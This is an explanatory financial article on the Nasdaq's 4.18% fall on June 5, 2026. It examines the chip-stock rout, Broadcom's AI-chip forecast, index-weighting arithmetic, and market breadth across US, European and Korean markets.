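# The Nasdaq's 4.2% fall and the chip-stock rout of June 5, 2026

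## The chip-stock rally before June 5

On Friday, June 5, 2026, the Nasdaq composite, a US share index heavy in technology companies, fell 4.18%. It was the index's worst day in 14 months, according to Axios' *Chips sector bloodbath drags Nasdaq down 4.2%* (2026). The S&P 500, which follows about 500 large American companies, fell 2.64%. The main index of chipmakers' shares fell 10.3%, its largest one-day loss since March 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic hit the financial markets. Two days earlier, Broadcom, which designs chips for artificial intelligence, had disappointed investors with a sales forecast. On Friday morning, a strong jobs report made it more likely that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would raise interest rates. Before the fall, chip stocks had nearly doubled in five months, with most of the gain coming in the last few weeks.

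### The three indexes

A share index combines the prices of many shares into one number. The Nasdaq composite covers nearly every share on the Nasdaq exchange, where many of the biggest technology companies trade. The Nasdaq-100 covers only about 100 of the largest companies there and excludes financial ones. The S&P 500 covers banks, drugmakers, oil companies and retailers as well as technology. The PHLX (Philadelphia) Semiconductor index, or chip index, which traders often call by its ticker, SOX, is much narrower. It tracks 30 semiconductor companies and excludes dividends from its returns, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026).

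All three indexes give more weight to companies with a higher market value, which is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. Nvidia, the largest chipmaker, lost more than $300 billion of market value when its shares fell about 6% on June 5, according to *Chip slump erases $1.3 trillion in stock market value* (2026), a Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News. So it must have been worth around $5 trillion beforehand. Micron, which makes memory chips, had passed $1 trillion in late May. A 1% move in Nvidia therefore shifted the S&P 500 roughly five times as far as a 1% move in Micron, and the smallest companies in the index barely affected it.

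The indexes can move differently when a few very large companies do badly. The chip index uses an adjusted form of market-value weighting, which limits the influence of its very largest members. On June 2 it rose 5.9%, but the Nasdaq composite gained only 7 points, to 27,114.90, because some of the largest companies fell, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) for that day. The next day Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon each fell between 2.5% and 3.6%. The S&P 500 lost 0.7% and the Nasdaq composite 0.9%, while the chip index gained another 1.4%, according to the *Stock Market Update* of June 3. The two broad indexes therefore peaked on Tuesday, June 2, and the chip index on Wednesday, June 3.

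### What investors meant by the AI trade

The "AI trade" was the buying of shares in companies that investors expected to profit from spending on AI, mainly sellers of hardware such as processors, memory, chipmaking machines, and data-center equipment. The companies doing the spending could fall while their suppliers rose, as happened on June 2. Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that it would raise $80 billion by issuing new shares to pay for more AI infrastructure. Its stock fell 3.8%, because new shares dilute existing owners' holdings and investors were already uneasy about the scale of the spending. Among its likely suppliers, Coherent and Lumentum, which make optical parts for data centers, rose 17.6% and 13.7%, and the glass and fiber maker Corning rose 13.4%. Utilities also gained because investors expected data centers to need power, while software shares fell 2.8%.

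Memory chips are the clearest example of why hardware makers attracted so much money. A new chip factory is expensive and takes years to build, so supply can hardly grow in the short run. When demand for memory from AI data centers rose sharply, prices jumped, and most of the increase became profit. Axios' *Semiconductor stocks just had their best quarter ever* (2026) reports that Micron, whose products investors had long seen as a commodity, earned $1.91 a share in the quarter that ended in May 2025 and $25.11 in the same quarter of 2026, about 13 times as much. Micron published the 2026 figure only in late June, so traders did not have it on June 5, but it was clear well before then that earnings were rising.

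Real earnings therefore supported the rise in chip shares. But a share's price depends on many years of profit, and investors could not know how long customers would keep spending at that rate.

### From the March low to the June record

The rally began while the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. They had struck Iran, and Iran had retaliated and in effect closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage for much of the world's oil trade. Stocks slumped through March, when the S&P 500 lost 5.1%, according to S&P Global's *Major US stock indexes fall over 5% in March* (2026). The first quarter of 2026 was the index's worst opening quarter since 2022, according to Morningstar's *A wild first quarter comes to an end*.

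Stocks began to recover on March 31 on talk of peace in the Iran war. The Nasdaq composite rose 3.83% that day and the S&P 500 rose 2.91%, according to TheStreet Pro's *Talk of Peace in Iran War Stirs Animal Spirits on Wall Street*, which also raised the possibility that this was only a brief rally within a longer decline. That doubt was reasonable, because oil still cost more than $100 a barrel and the S&P 500 remained below its average for the previous 200 trading days, a level many traders watch.

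Stocks kept rising anyway. Over that first week the S&P 500 gained 3.4% and the chip index 5.0% (Briefing.com, *Weekly Wrap*). On April 15 the S&P 500 closed at a record 7,022 (NTD, *S&P 500 Hits Record High as US Stocks Recover*), so it had recovered the war's losses in about two weeks. By Friday, May 29 it stood at 7,580.06 and had risen for nine weeks in a row, its longest run since 2023 (WTOP, *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 5/29/2026*, 2026). A nine-week run had happened only ten times since the Second World War (Benzinga, *Micron's Best Month Since 1985 Powers A 9-Week S&P 500 Rally*, 2026). A fund tracking the S&P 500 had gained roughly 20% since the March low, and one tracking the Nasdaq-100 had gained 30%.

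Chip shares rose faster and less smoothly. On May 12 the chip index fell as much as 6.8%, its biggest intraday drop in over a year, before recovering part of the loss. It was up more than 60% for 2026 at that point, according to The Star's *A worrying trend as chip stocks drag market lower* (2026). On May 26 analysts at the bank UBS raised their price target for Micron from $535 to $1,625, and the shares jumped 19.3%, taking the company's market value past $1 trillion. The chip index rose 5.5% that day, according to the *Stock Market Update* of May 26.

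Shares of Marvell, another designer of data-center chips, rose 32.5% on June 2, their best day since they began trading in 2000, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a trade show in Taipei that Marvell would be the "next trillion-dollar company". *Wall Street holds steadier as AI stocks recover* (Choe, 2026) reported that critics saw this as a sign of overheating because one remark from a competitor's boss had added billions of dollars to a company's value. Shares of both Marvell and Micron had more than tripled since the start of the year.

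For other companies, the clearest figures are Axios's for the whole second quarter. They run to June 30, so they include the June 5 fall and any later price moves, and are only a rough guide to which shares were leading at the peak.

| Company | Main business | Share price gain, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Processors | 216.4% |
| Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) | Processors and AI chips | More than 185.6% |
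| Applied Materials, KLA, Lam Research | Chipmaking equipment | More than 100% each |
| Broadcom | Custom AI chips and networking | 22% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | 14.7% |

Nvidia and Broadcom, the big winners of the AI boom's earlier years, come last. By the spring of 2026 investors were buying makers of memory, ordinary processors and equipment, and the sharpest gains were in companies they had until recently considered rather dull.

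### How large the run-up was

Reports of the fall give different figures for the gain before it. Reuters reported that the chip index was up 73% for the year at the close on June 5, after falling 12% over the two sessions of June 4 and 5. The index therefore closed on June 5 at 1.73 times its level at the start of the year and 88% of its level on June 3. Dividing 1.73 by 0.88 gives 1.97, so the index was up about 97% for the year at its June 3 peak.

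The daily moves give the same result. The index fell 2.2% on June 4, according to that day's *Stock Market Update*, and 10.3% on June 5, which left it at 0.978 × 0.897 = 0.877 of its June 3 peak. It was then 1.73 times its 2025 close, so the peak was 1.73 / 0.877 = 1.97 times that close. EconoTimes reports that the index closed 2025 at 7,083.13, so the June 3 record was just under 14,000 points.

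The index had gained about 75% by late May, according to a Financial Times figure cited by Financial News (2026), and it rose a good deal further in the following days. Reuters' numbers imply a gain of about 93% through Thursday, June 4. The Associated Press reported that a chip index was up "nearly 85%" through the same day. AP did not name the index, and it was probably using a different one, since there are several for chip shares. Some websites wrongly give the gain before the fall as about 70%, most likely because they used the 73% gain that remained after it.

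Most of the gain came after March. Axios reports that the chip index rose 87.8% in the second quarter, the largest rise in records going back to 1994, and that by June 30 it had more than doubled since New Year. Together, these figures imply that the index was already up at least about 6% for the year when April began, so it rose at most about 85% from the close on March 31 to the record on June 3. *Wall Street dumped nearly $1 trillion in tech stocks by midday* (Roytburg, 2026) reports a gain of nearly 100% "in a matter of weeks", presumably because it measures from the lower close on March 30, when chip shares fell sharply.

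On June 3 the Nasdaq composite was up 15.5% for the year and the S&P 500 was up 10.4%. Those were good gains for five months, but chip stocks had risen far more.

### Inflation, oil and a new Fed chair

The economy was sound during the rally, but inflation was high. The Fed was holding the federal funds rate, the short-term interest rate it uses to steer borrowing costs, at 3.50% to 3.75%. Inflation had been above the Fed's 2% target for five years, according to *Tech stocks lead market bloodbath* (Ma, 2026), and the war had pushed it higher by raising oil prices. In late May, the personal consumption expenditures index, the price measure used for the Fed's target, showed its highest annual rate since 2023, according to *Dow Joins Record Run as S&P 500 Extends Streak* (Schaeffer's Investment Research, 2026).

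President Donald Trump's administration had negotiated three truces, but the two sides were still exchanging airstrikes and the Strait of Hormuz had not reopened to normal traffic, as The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower as chips slide* (2026) reported. US crude oil settled at $96.08 a barrel on June 3.

Investors had largely given up on rate cuts before the June 5 jobs report, judging by bond yields. The yield on two-year US government debt, which tends to follow investors' expectations of Fed policy, rose 0.42 percentage points in March, to 3.80%, according to the *Stock Market Update* for March 31. By June 3 it was 4.09%, well above the top of the Fed's target range.

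Investors also had a new Fed chair, Kevin Warsh, who had not yet led a rate-setting meeting when stocks fell. His "debut" would come at the mid-June meeting, according to a headline on the page of the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数涨幅扩大至6% 续刷记录新高* (2026). Investors still largely had to guess how he would respond to inflation.

### Warnings before the fall

Some press reports expressed unease well before June 5. In mid-May, The Star's headline about the chip index's stumble began "A worrying trend". On June 3, when the broad indexes were already slipping, some analysts suggested that investors might sell their largest holdings to raise cash for the coming share sale of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and for other big stock market debuts expected to follow.

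Research on past booms gives such worries some support. Rapid share issuance, rising volatility and accelerating gains can help identify booms that later collapse, according to work that Axios summarized a few weeks after the fall. Chip stocks in early June showed at least the accelerating gains, and many new shares were on the way from Alphabet and SpaceX. But these signs are poor guides to when a boom will end. An investor who sold the chip index during the scare of May 12, when it was up a little over 60% for the year, would have missed a further rise of about a fifth. Even after the June 5 fall, the index closed higher than it had been during that scare. Buying after every drop had worked for two months, and many traders had come to rely on it.

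Broadcom's report, late on June 3, gave doubters firmer grounds for their doubts. The chip index was down nearly 6% at one point the next morning but recovered most of the loss by the close. One strategist quoted that day in Semafor's *Chip stocks fall after extended rally* (2026) said "We're due for a rest" and predicted "at least a mini step back".

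## What fell on June 5, and what rose

The Nasdaq composite fell 1,121.53 points, or 4.18%, on June 5 to close at 25,709.43. The S&P 500 lost 200.57 points, or 2.64%, to close at 7,383.74. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost 695.15 points, or 1.35%, to close at 50,866.78, according to Michael West Media's *Wall Street ends sharply lower as chips stocks slide* (2026). The Nasdaq-100 fell 4.77%, and the chip index fell 10.3%, to roughly 12,250 points.

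The S&P 500 had its largest one-day loss since October 10, 2025, when the Trump administration threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods (Troise and Veiga, 2026, *Markets have worst day since October as tech stocks lead the way*). The Nasdaq composite last had a worse day on April 10, 2025, when, according to Fortune (2025), it fell 4.31% after Trump put the total tariff on China at 145%. The Nasdaq-100 also had its biggest drop since April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Nasdaq 100 slides 4.8% as traders dump tech stocks* (2026).

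The June 5 losses were lopsided, falling most heavily on chipmakers. The broad market had done clearly worse on April 10, 2025, when the S&P 500 lost 3.46% and the Dow 2.5%, but the chip index had not fallen as far in a day since March 2020.

Friday's fall also ended the S&P 500's run of nine weekly gains. The index had closed on Thursday at 7,584.31, about four points above the previous Friday's close, so the week's entire 2.6% loss came on Friday. The S&P 500 was still up 7.9% for the year, and the Nasdaq composite about 10.5%.

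### How the session went

The Labor Department published its jobs report an hour before the stock market opened, and bond yields jumped at once. Shares opened only slightly lower, but their losses grew for most of the day.

Several widely read reports of the fall date from the middle of the session and understate the final losses. Mediaite's *S&P 500, Nasdaq Post Worst Day of Year Amid AI Stock Slump*, citing CNN, put the S&P 500 down 1.8%, the Nasdaq composite down 3%, and a popular fund of memory-chip shares down 12%. A Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *Wall Street slumps as chips slide, robust jobs data stokes fears*, had the chip index down 8.1% and the Nasdaq composite down 3.1%. At that point the Nasdaq's loss was its largest since October 2025 and the chip index's was its largest since the tariff rout of April 2025, but both comparisons were out of date by the close.

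The selling grew heavier late in the day, and it did not hit all chipmakers equally. In the afternoon, the chip index was down almost 8.5%, with Marvell down 12%, Micron 11%, AMD 10.5% and Broadcom 7.5%, according to another Reuters story, Randewich's *Chip selloff erases over $1 trillion in stock market value*. By the close, Marvell had lost 17% and Micron 13%, according to the closing version of that story, *US listed chipmakers' slump erases $1.3 trillion in stock market value* (Reuters, 2026). Nvidia was down about 6% in both versions. Marvell therefore fell nearly 6% from its afternoon price, while Nvidia fell little or not at all.

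Investors traded about 22.9 billion shares on American exchanges, 13% more than the average for the previous 20 sessions.

### The shares that fell

Micron fell 13.3%, the most of any company in the S&P 500. Marvell, which was a candidate to join the index but not yet a member, fell further.

| Company | Fall on June 5 | Market value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Marvell | About 17% | About $50 billion (estimate) |
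| Micron | 13.3% | About $150 billion |
| Intel | About 11% | About $60 billion (estimate) |
| AMD | Almost 11% | About $85 billion (estimate) |
| Broadcom | 7.9% | About $145 billion (estimate) |
| Nvidia | 6.2% | More than $300 billion |

Reuters published the dollar figures for Nvidia and Micron. The Marvell estimate is based on its market value, which Michael West Media put at more than $270 billion. The other three estimates are based on the companies' weights in the Nasdaq composite, which are proportional to market value. For example, Broadcom's weight was about 37% of Nvidia's. If Nvidia was worth around $5 trillion before the fall, Broadcom was worth a little over $1.8 trillion, and its 7.9% drop erased about $145 billion. The available weights are not from June 5, so these three figures could easily be off by a tenth or more.

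Marvell, Micron, Intel and AMD, which had led the spring rally, fell most, losing between about 11% and 17%. Nvidia and Broadcom, which had lagged behind them, fell least. Broadcom, whose forecast had started the selling, had already fallen further on Thursday, and was down almost 20% over the two days.

The biggest buyers of AI hardware also fell. Ma described the declines at Meta, Amazon and Microsoft as more modest than the chipmakers', but that fits Amazon and Microsoft better than Meta, which lost 5.5%, nearly as much as Nvidia. Meta also faced a press report that day that it might sell new shares to pay for AI infrastructure. Investors had pushed Alphabet's stock down for the same reason three days earlier.

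Some of Friday's losses had nothing to do with AI. Lululemon, which sells sports clothing, fell 8.6% after cutting its profit forecast.

### The $1.3 trillion figure

Reuters calculated that chipmakers whose shares trade in the United States lost about $1.3 trillion of market value on June 5. Such a figure is each company's number of shares multiplied by the fall in its share price, added up across all the companies. Only a small part of the shares changed hands, but the prices of those trades set the value of all the rest, so the loss does not mean that investors withdrew $1.3 trillion from the market.

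The same news agency had reported a loss of "over $1 trillion" that afternoon, and both figures are still quoted. They are consistent, because the chip index was down almost 8.5% at the time of the first report and 10.3% at the time of the second. If a 10.3% fall corresponds to $1.3 trillion, an 8.5% fall corresponds to about $1.07 trillion. Micron's reported loss also grew, from $127 billion to about $150 billion. The Michael West Media report combines closing prices with the earlier phrase, "more than" $1 trillion, which was still true but understated the loss by almost a quarter.

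Roytburg reported a third figure, a loss of nearly $1 trillion in technology stocks by midday. It is not comparable with the other two because it was measured earlier in the day and covers a different group of companies.

Nvidia and Micron together account for more than a third of the $1.3 trillion loss. Adding the estimates for Broadcom, AMD, Intel and Marvell brings the total for the six companies in the table to about $800 billion. The other $500 billion or so must have come from the rest of the industry, such as the makers of chipmaking equipment, and probably from foreign chip companies whose shares also trade in New York.

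### How a chip rout becomes a 4.2% fall in the Nasdaq

A company's effect on an index that weights its members by market value follows a simple rule:

contribution = weight × return

The weight is the company's share of the index's total value just before the move, and the return is the stock's percentage change that day. All the members' contributions add up to the change in the index.

MarketBeat's mid-June *Fidelity NASDAQ Composite Index ETF (ONEQ) Holdings List* gives the weights in a fund that tracks the Nasdaq composite. The last column of the table below converts each contribution into index points, using Thursday's close of 26,830.96.

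| Company | Weight | Return | Contribution (percentage points) | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 11.64% | −6.2% | −0.72 | −194 |
| Broadcom | 4.28% | −7.9% | −0.34 | −91 |
| Micron | 2.41% | −13.3% | −0.32 | −86 |
| AMD | 1.78% | −11% | −0.20 | −53 |
| Intel | 1.23% | −11% | −0.14 | −36 |
| Marvell | 0.53% | −17% | −0.09 | −24 |

Nvidia lowered the index by far the most of the six stocks even though it fell the least, while Marvell's fall, the largest, hardly moved the index. Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron together took off 1.38 percentage points, a third of the index's fall. Using weights from a different date makes little difference. Nasdaq (2026), the company that runs the index, published June 30 weights of 10.59% for Nvidia, 3.92% for Broadcom and 2.85% for Micron, which give a combined contribution of 1.35 points.

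Together, the six companies account for 1.8 of the 4.18 points. Semiconductor companies and their equipment suppliers made up 27.7% of the fund. Nvidia and Broadcom made up 15.9% of the fund and contributed 1.06 points. The other chip companies made up 11.8% of the fund and must on average have fallen a little more than the chip index, because Nvidia and Broadcom fell less than it did. If the others fell 11%, they contributed another 1.3 points, which brings the industry's total to roughly 2.4.

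Chipmakers therefore caused somewhat more than half of the Nasdaq composite's fall. The other stocks in the index caused the remaining 1.8 percentage points. They made up about 72% of the index by value, so they must have fallen by about 2.5% on average. If every chip stock had closed unchanged, the index would still have lost nearly 2%, which is a bad day by ordinary standards.

The other indexes fell by different amounts for the same reason. The Nasdaq-100 fell more than the composite because it lacks the thousands of smaller companies that dilute the effect of the largest technology companies. The S&P 500's technology sector fell 5.8%, but the index also holds many large companies in industries that did well that day.

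The Dow fell least, partly because Nvidia, which replaced Intel in the index in 2024, was its only member among the six companies in the table. The Dow also weights its 30 members by share price rather than market value. In mid-June, Microsoft's shares cost about $394 and Nvidia's about $209, so Microsoft had nearly twice Nvidia's influence on the index, although Nvidia was worth far more. The 6.2% fall in Nvidia, the world's most valuable chipmaker, therefore did the Dow little harm.

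### What rose

About half of the companies in the S&P 500 rose on June 5, the index's worst day in eight months. Shortly before 3 p.m., 266 of its roughly 500 members were up. Troise and Veiga described the split between rising and falling stocks at the close as roughly even.

Consumer staples, the makers and sellers of food and household goods, rose about 2%, the most of the 11 sectors. Health care also rose. People buy groceries and medicine even when the economy is weak, so investors often move into these shares to reduce risk without leaving the stock market. The biggest individual gains had other causes. Cooper Companies, which makes contact lenses, rose 8.6% after its quarterly results beat analysts' estimates.

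Fourteen stocks in the S&P 500 reached their highest price in a year on June 5, and only three reached their lowest. In a general panic, the lows would far outnumber the highs. Many investors seem instead to have moved money between parts of the stock market, at least among big companies.

These gains did little to lift the Nasdaq composite. Consumer staples made up only 4.8% of the fund that tracks it, so a 2% rise in all of them would have added about 0.1 percentage points, less than Intel's fall alone subtracted.

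Smaller companies had a much worse day than the even split in the S&P 500 suggests. On the New York Stock Exchange, about three shares fell for every one that rose. On the Nasdaq exchange, 3,737 fell and 1,074 rose, and new lows outnumbered new highs by 178 to 83. Part of the Nasdaq gap arises because the exchange's tally includes about 1,400 more securities than the Nasdaq composite, which excludes funds, preferred shares and warrants (rights to buy a share later at a set price). But even if nearly all of those extras had fallen, about two members of the composite would have fallen for every one that rose.

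Most of these companies have no direct connection with AI chips. The composite includes 902 health care securities, which make up 5% of its value, and 661 financial ones, which make up less than 3%. Their losses barely affected the index, and disappointment over Broadcom does not explain them. Higher interest rates are a more likely explanation, because small companies tend to depend more on borrowing than large ones.

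### Bitcoin, Europe and South Korea

Bitcoin fell 4.1% on June 5. Coinbase, which runs a digital-currency exchange, fell 7.1%, and Strategy, which holds a large stock of bitcoin, fell 6.9%. Demand for AI chips has no obvious bearing on bitcoin's price, but either of two other links could explain the fall. Bitcoin pays no interest, so it becomes less attractive when interest rates rise, and many of its owners also tend to buy fast-rising technology shares. Moves of 4% are fairly common for bitcoin, however, so this one is weak evidence for any explanation.

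Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, fell 2% to $93.09 a barrel. Bad news from the Gulf had usually made oil prices jump that spring, so a new scare about the Iran war is unlikely to have caused the day's stock losses.

European markets were mixed, but chip shares there fell. The markets were still open when the American jobs report came out in the early afternoon, European time, so closing prices don't show how much of the day's moves came from the report and how much from earlier worries about chips.

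Investors in Seoul sold memory-chip shares on a scale close to that of the American rout before the US jobs report showed how strong the labor market was. The Kospi, South Korea's main share index, fell 5.54% on Friday, more than the Nasdaq composite. SK Hynix, which competes with Micron in memory chips, fell 9.92%. The Korean market closes at 3:30 p.m., which in June is 2:30 a.m. in New York, six hours before the Labor Department published the jobs figures.

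The Kospi is a good gauge of feeling about memory chips because SK Hynix and its larger rival Samsung Electronics make up a large part of it. It is less clear what set off Friday's selling in Seoul. Broadcom had published its forecast early on Thursday morning, Korean time, so investors there had already had a full session to respond to it. The newer information on Friday was that American chip shares had fallen on Thursday, but they were down only 2.2% by the close, which is modest news for a 10% drop in SK Hynix.

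## Broadcom's forecast and doubts about AI chip demand

Most accounts of the rout begin with Broadcom. After the market closed on Wednesday, June 3, the company reported record sales and forecast even faster growth, yet its shares fell steeply over the next two sessions. The forecast raised fresh concerns about the strength of the AI investment boom, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed amid tech pullback* (2026). There was little evidence for those concerns in Broadcom's June figures and even less in its September results.

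### What Broadcom sells, and to whom

In the quarter that ended on May 3, Broadcom got 49% of its revenue from AI chips, 19% from other chips, and 32% from software. Much of the software revenue came from VMware, whose programs help companies run their own servers.

Broadcom's AI business consists of custom AI chips and networking chips, which carry data between the thousands of processors in a data center. The best-known custom chip is Google's tensor processing unit, or TPU. A company that buys as much computing as Google can save money by using a processor built for its own work, and it becomes less dependent on Nvidia. Broadcom supplies the design expertise and much of the underlying technology, according to *Broadcom revenue miss stuns Wall Street, and its stock sinks after-hours* (Wheatley, 2026).

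Constellation Research's *Broadcom sees Q3 revenue growth of 84%* (2026) quotes what Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, told analysts on June 3 about each of six main customers. Companies often measure AI chip orders by the electric power the finished systems will draw, in gigawatts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models and runs them partly on TPUs, was to get more than 1 gigawatt in 2026 and access to another 5 from 2027. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had committed to 1.3 gigawatts in 2027. Meta planned 3 gigawatts by the end of 2028. Google's agreement covered several generations of chips, and two unnamed customers had placed orders worth $6 billion.

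Broadcom's forecast is therefore close to the total of what a handful of the world's largest buyers of AI computing will receive in the coming months. Investors can't easily get that number from the customers' published spending plans, which combine chips with land, buildings and power equipment. But with so few customers, one late data center can noticeably change a quarter's sales, and the forecast leaves out chips that customers have ordered but that won't ship in the period.

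### How record results could disappoint

Broadcom (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $22.19 billion, up 48% from a year earlier. AI chip revenue rose 143% to $10.8 billion. New orders for AI chips exceeded $30 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 Earnings Call Highlights*, so orders were nearly three times AI chip revenue. For the quarter ending August 2, Broadcom forecast AI chip revenue of $16.0 billion, more than triple the year-earlier figure.

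The forecast was below analysts' estimates, by an amount that depends on the survey. TrendForce's *Broadcom Stops Short of Raising FY2027 US$100B AI Chip Sales Target* (2026) gives Bloomberg's average estimate as $17.2 billion, which puts the forecast 7% short. Reuters' *Broadcom's sales and AI chip forecast comes in below expectations, shares tumble* (2026) cites $16.36 billion from Visible Alpha, another firm that collects analysts' estimates, which puts it 2% short.

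| Item | Broadcom | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Second-quarter revenue | $22.19 billion | $22.07 billion to $22.27 billion |
| of which AI chips | $10.8 billion | $10.7 billion (Bloomberg) |
| of which software | $7.18 billion | $7.32 billion |
| Third-quarter revenue forecast | $29.4 billion | $28.54 billion (LSEG) |
| of which AI chips | $16.0 billion | $16.36 billion (Visible Alpha) or $17.2 billion (Bloomberg) |

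The "revenue miss" in many headlines was $80 million, or 0.4%, measured against the highest consensus estimate. Against lower estimates, Broadcom did not miss. The shortfall did not come from AI chips, whose revenue slightly beat expectations. Software revenue fell about $140 million short of the estimate in The Asia Business Daily's *Shift from AI Semiconductors to Defensive Stocks*.

Broadcom's third-quarter forecast for total revenue was comfortably above the consensus, but its forecast for AI chip revenue was below it. The company expected software revenue to rise from $7.2 billion to $8.9 billion, which would have done little to reassure investors who cared mainly about AI. It also expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, to fall from 77.1% to about 74%, because AI chips carry a lower margin than software.

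The longer-term forecast probably hurt the shares more than any of these numbers. The $16.0 billion figure was in the press release, which came out before Tan's call with analysts. Wheatley reported that the shares slipped at first and fell much further once Tan declined to raise Broadcom's March forecast of more than $100 billion for AI in fiscal 2027.

Some arithmetic shows why investors expected a higher number. Tan forecast AI chip revenue of $56 billion for fiscal 2026, which ended on November 1. Broadcom had booked $8.4 billion in the first quarter, according to TheStreet Pro's *We're Upgrading Our Broadcom Price Target and Rating*, so the fourth quarter had to bring in:

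56 − 8.4 − 10.8 − 16.0 = $20.8 billion

AI revenue would then grow 48% from the second quarter to the third and 30% from the third to the fourth. After a fourth quarter of $20.8 billion, it would need to grow only 7.5% a quarter to total $100 billion over the next four quarters. Either Tan was being cautious or Broadcom expected growth to slow abruptly within months.

Tan's other remarks suggest that he left the revenue figure unchanged out of caution. When a JPMorgan analyst asked about 2027, Tan said the company was "very much on track, if not stronger", but wouldn't give a more detailed forecast. He also said Broadcom would ship more than 10 gigawatts of AI chips that year, slightly more than it had previously estimated. More chips should bring in more money unless their prices fall, so the revenue figure looks more like a minimum that he saw no need to raise than a sign of trouble. Ben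 Bajarin, who heads the consultancy Creative Strategies, made much the same point to Reuters, saying that nothing in the earlier estimate had slowed down and that Broadcom "just didn't raise it".

The large volume of orders also suggests that Broadcom did not lack demand. Futurum Research's *Broadcom Q2 FY 2026* (2026) attributed the gap between bookings and shipments to customers ordering much further ahead than chip buyers normally do, and to limits on how much Broadcom could ship. A large order book doesn't show when the revenue will arrive, so a quarterly forecast can disappoint investors who paid for fast growth even while orders pile up.

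### The fall on June 4

Broadcom's shares fell almost 16% at their low on Thursday and closed down about 12.5%, their steepest drop since January 2025. The company had been worth about $2.27 trillion, so the day's loss was roughly $283 billion. An early version of the story, Reuters' *Broadcom set to shed US$300 billion in value* (2026), shows that the $315 billion figure also in circulation was based on premarket prices.

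Such a loss is far out of proportion to a $1.2 billion shortfall in one quarter's expected sales. It makes more sense as a drop in what investors would pay for many years of growth, and especially as a reversal of their recent enthusiasm. The shares had risen 15% in the two weeks before the report, after strong results from Marvell, according to Reuters' *Broadcom set to shed $300 billion in value* (2026). Thursday's 12.5% fall took Broadcom back almost exactly to its price two weeks earlier (1.15 × 0.875 = 1.006).

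At least 22 analysts raised their price targets for Broadcom even as the shares fell. The median target rose to $500, a little over 4% above Wednesday's close. Stacy Rasgon of the research firm Bernstein expected the shares to "take a pause" for a couple of quarters. Before the report, Broadcom traded at 29.9 times its expected earnings, slightly above the S&P 500's 27.9. Thursday's fall lowered Broadcom's ratio to about 26, assuming the earnings estimates didn't change.

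Broadcom's shares fell 12.5% and then another 7.9% on Friday, a two-day loss of about 19%, or some $440 billion in market value. Friday's drop accounted for about $157 billion, slightly more than the estimate based on the company's weight in the Nasdaq composite. The shares lost less over the whole week, just over 13% according to Axios, because they had climbed before the report.

Other chipmakers fell on Thursday too, though much less. During the session Marvell was down nearly 5%, while AMD, Intel, Micron and the phone-chip maker Qualcomm were down between 1.6% and 6.5%. Micron's loss reached nearly 8% at one point.

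On Thursday, the Dow rose 1.73% to a record and the S&P 500 gained 0.41%. Nine of the S&P 500's 11 sectors rose, led by health care and financial companies. Banks and small companies led the rally as oil prices and bond yields fell, according to AP (2026). The technology sector lost 1.43%, and Dittman (2026), in *Broadcom Can't Cap Dow's 874-Point Bounce*, attributed nearly all of that loss to a single chip stock.

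The Nasdaq composite slipped 0.09% in the first regular session in which investors could trade on Broadcom's forecast. Broadcom's fall alone would have taken more than half a percentage point off the index, even at the stock's mid-June weight of 4.28%, which was lower than its weight before the fall. The other stocks in the index therefore rose on average.

The timing makes it hard to blame Broadcom for most of Friday's rout. Investors had the forecast, Tan's remarks and the analysts' notes for a full trading day on Thursday, and the chip index fell 2.2%. On Friday it fell more than four times as much. Some of that may have been a delayed reaction, since large funds can take days to sell and some of Thursday's buyers may have changed their minds overnight. But the delayed reaction would have to account for most of Friday's fall, and it would not explain why so many small companies with no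 stake in AI chips rose on Thursday and fell on Friday.

### What the forecast implied for other chipmakers

Broadcom's customers also buy from its competitors. The large technology companies were expected to spend more than $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from around $400 billion in 2025, and a decision to spend less would have hurt nearly every supplier. An investor who read Broadcom's forecast as the first sign of such a decision had good reason to sell Nvidia, Marvell and Micron as well.

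Broadcom's soft forecast might also have meant that it was losing business to rivals. Marvell had said in late May that its custom chip sales would pass $10 billion in 2029, and Nvidia's chips compete with custom ones. If Broadcom was losing business to either company, that company's shares should have risen. But Marvell fell about 17% on Friday, more than twice as much as Broadcom. Marvell's shares were far more expensive, at 61.7 times expected earnings, so they had further to fall if investors became less willing to pay for distant growth.

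The link is even weaker for memory. AI processors need memory whoever designs them, so Micron can do well whether Google's TPUs or Nvidia's chips sell better. The memory news in Broadcom's report was, if anything, good for Micron. Broadcom's executives said they were "very comfortable" because they had secured supplies for 2026 and 2027 during a shortage. A shortage that makes customers secure memory more than a year ahead supports high prices. Intel and AMD also sell ordinary processors, and a forecast for custom AI chips contains very little information about demand for them.

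Some professional investors were already making such distinctions on Thursday. Dennis Palmer, chief investment officer at Montis Financial, told The Asia Business Daily that AI shares "are not all the same" and that each had different expectations built into its price. Mark Malek of Siebert Financial thought the problem was less Broadcom's earnings than the conditions under which investors had priced its shares. On Friday investors made few such distinctions. By then they were probably selling chip shares as a group, for reasons that went beyond Broadcom's order book.

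### Who pays for the data centers

A related worry was that customers might not be able to pay for all the chips they wanted. In the first week of June, one of the richest customers turned to the stock market to raise cash.

Alphabet increased its planned share sale from $80 billion to $84.75 billion when it set the terms on June 2, according to Alphabet (2026). The total consisted of $18 billion of ordinary shares, $16.75 billion of preferred shares that convert into ordinary ones in 2029, a $10 billion investment by Berkshire Hathaway, and a program to sell up to $40 billion of shares gradually. The banks handling the sale then used their options to buy more, which took the total to $90 billion, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings*.

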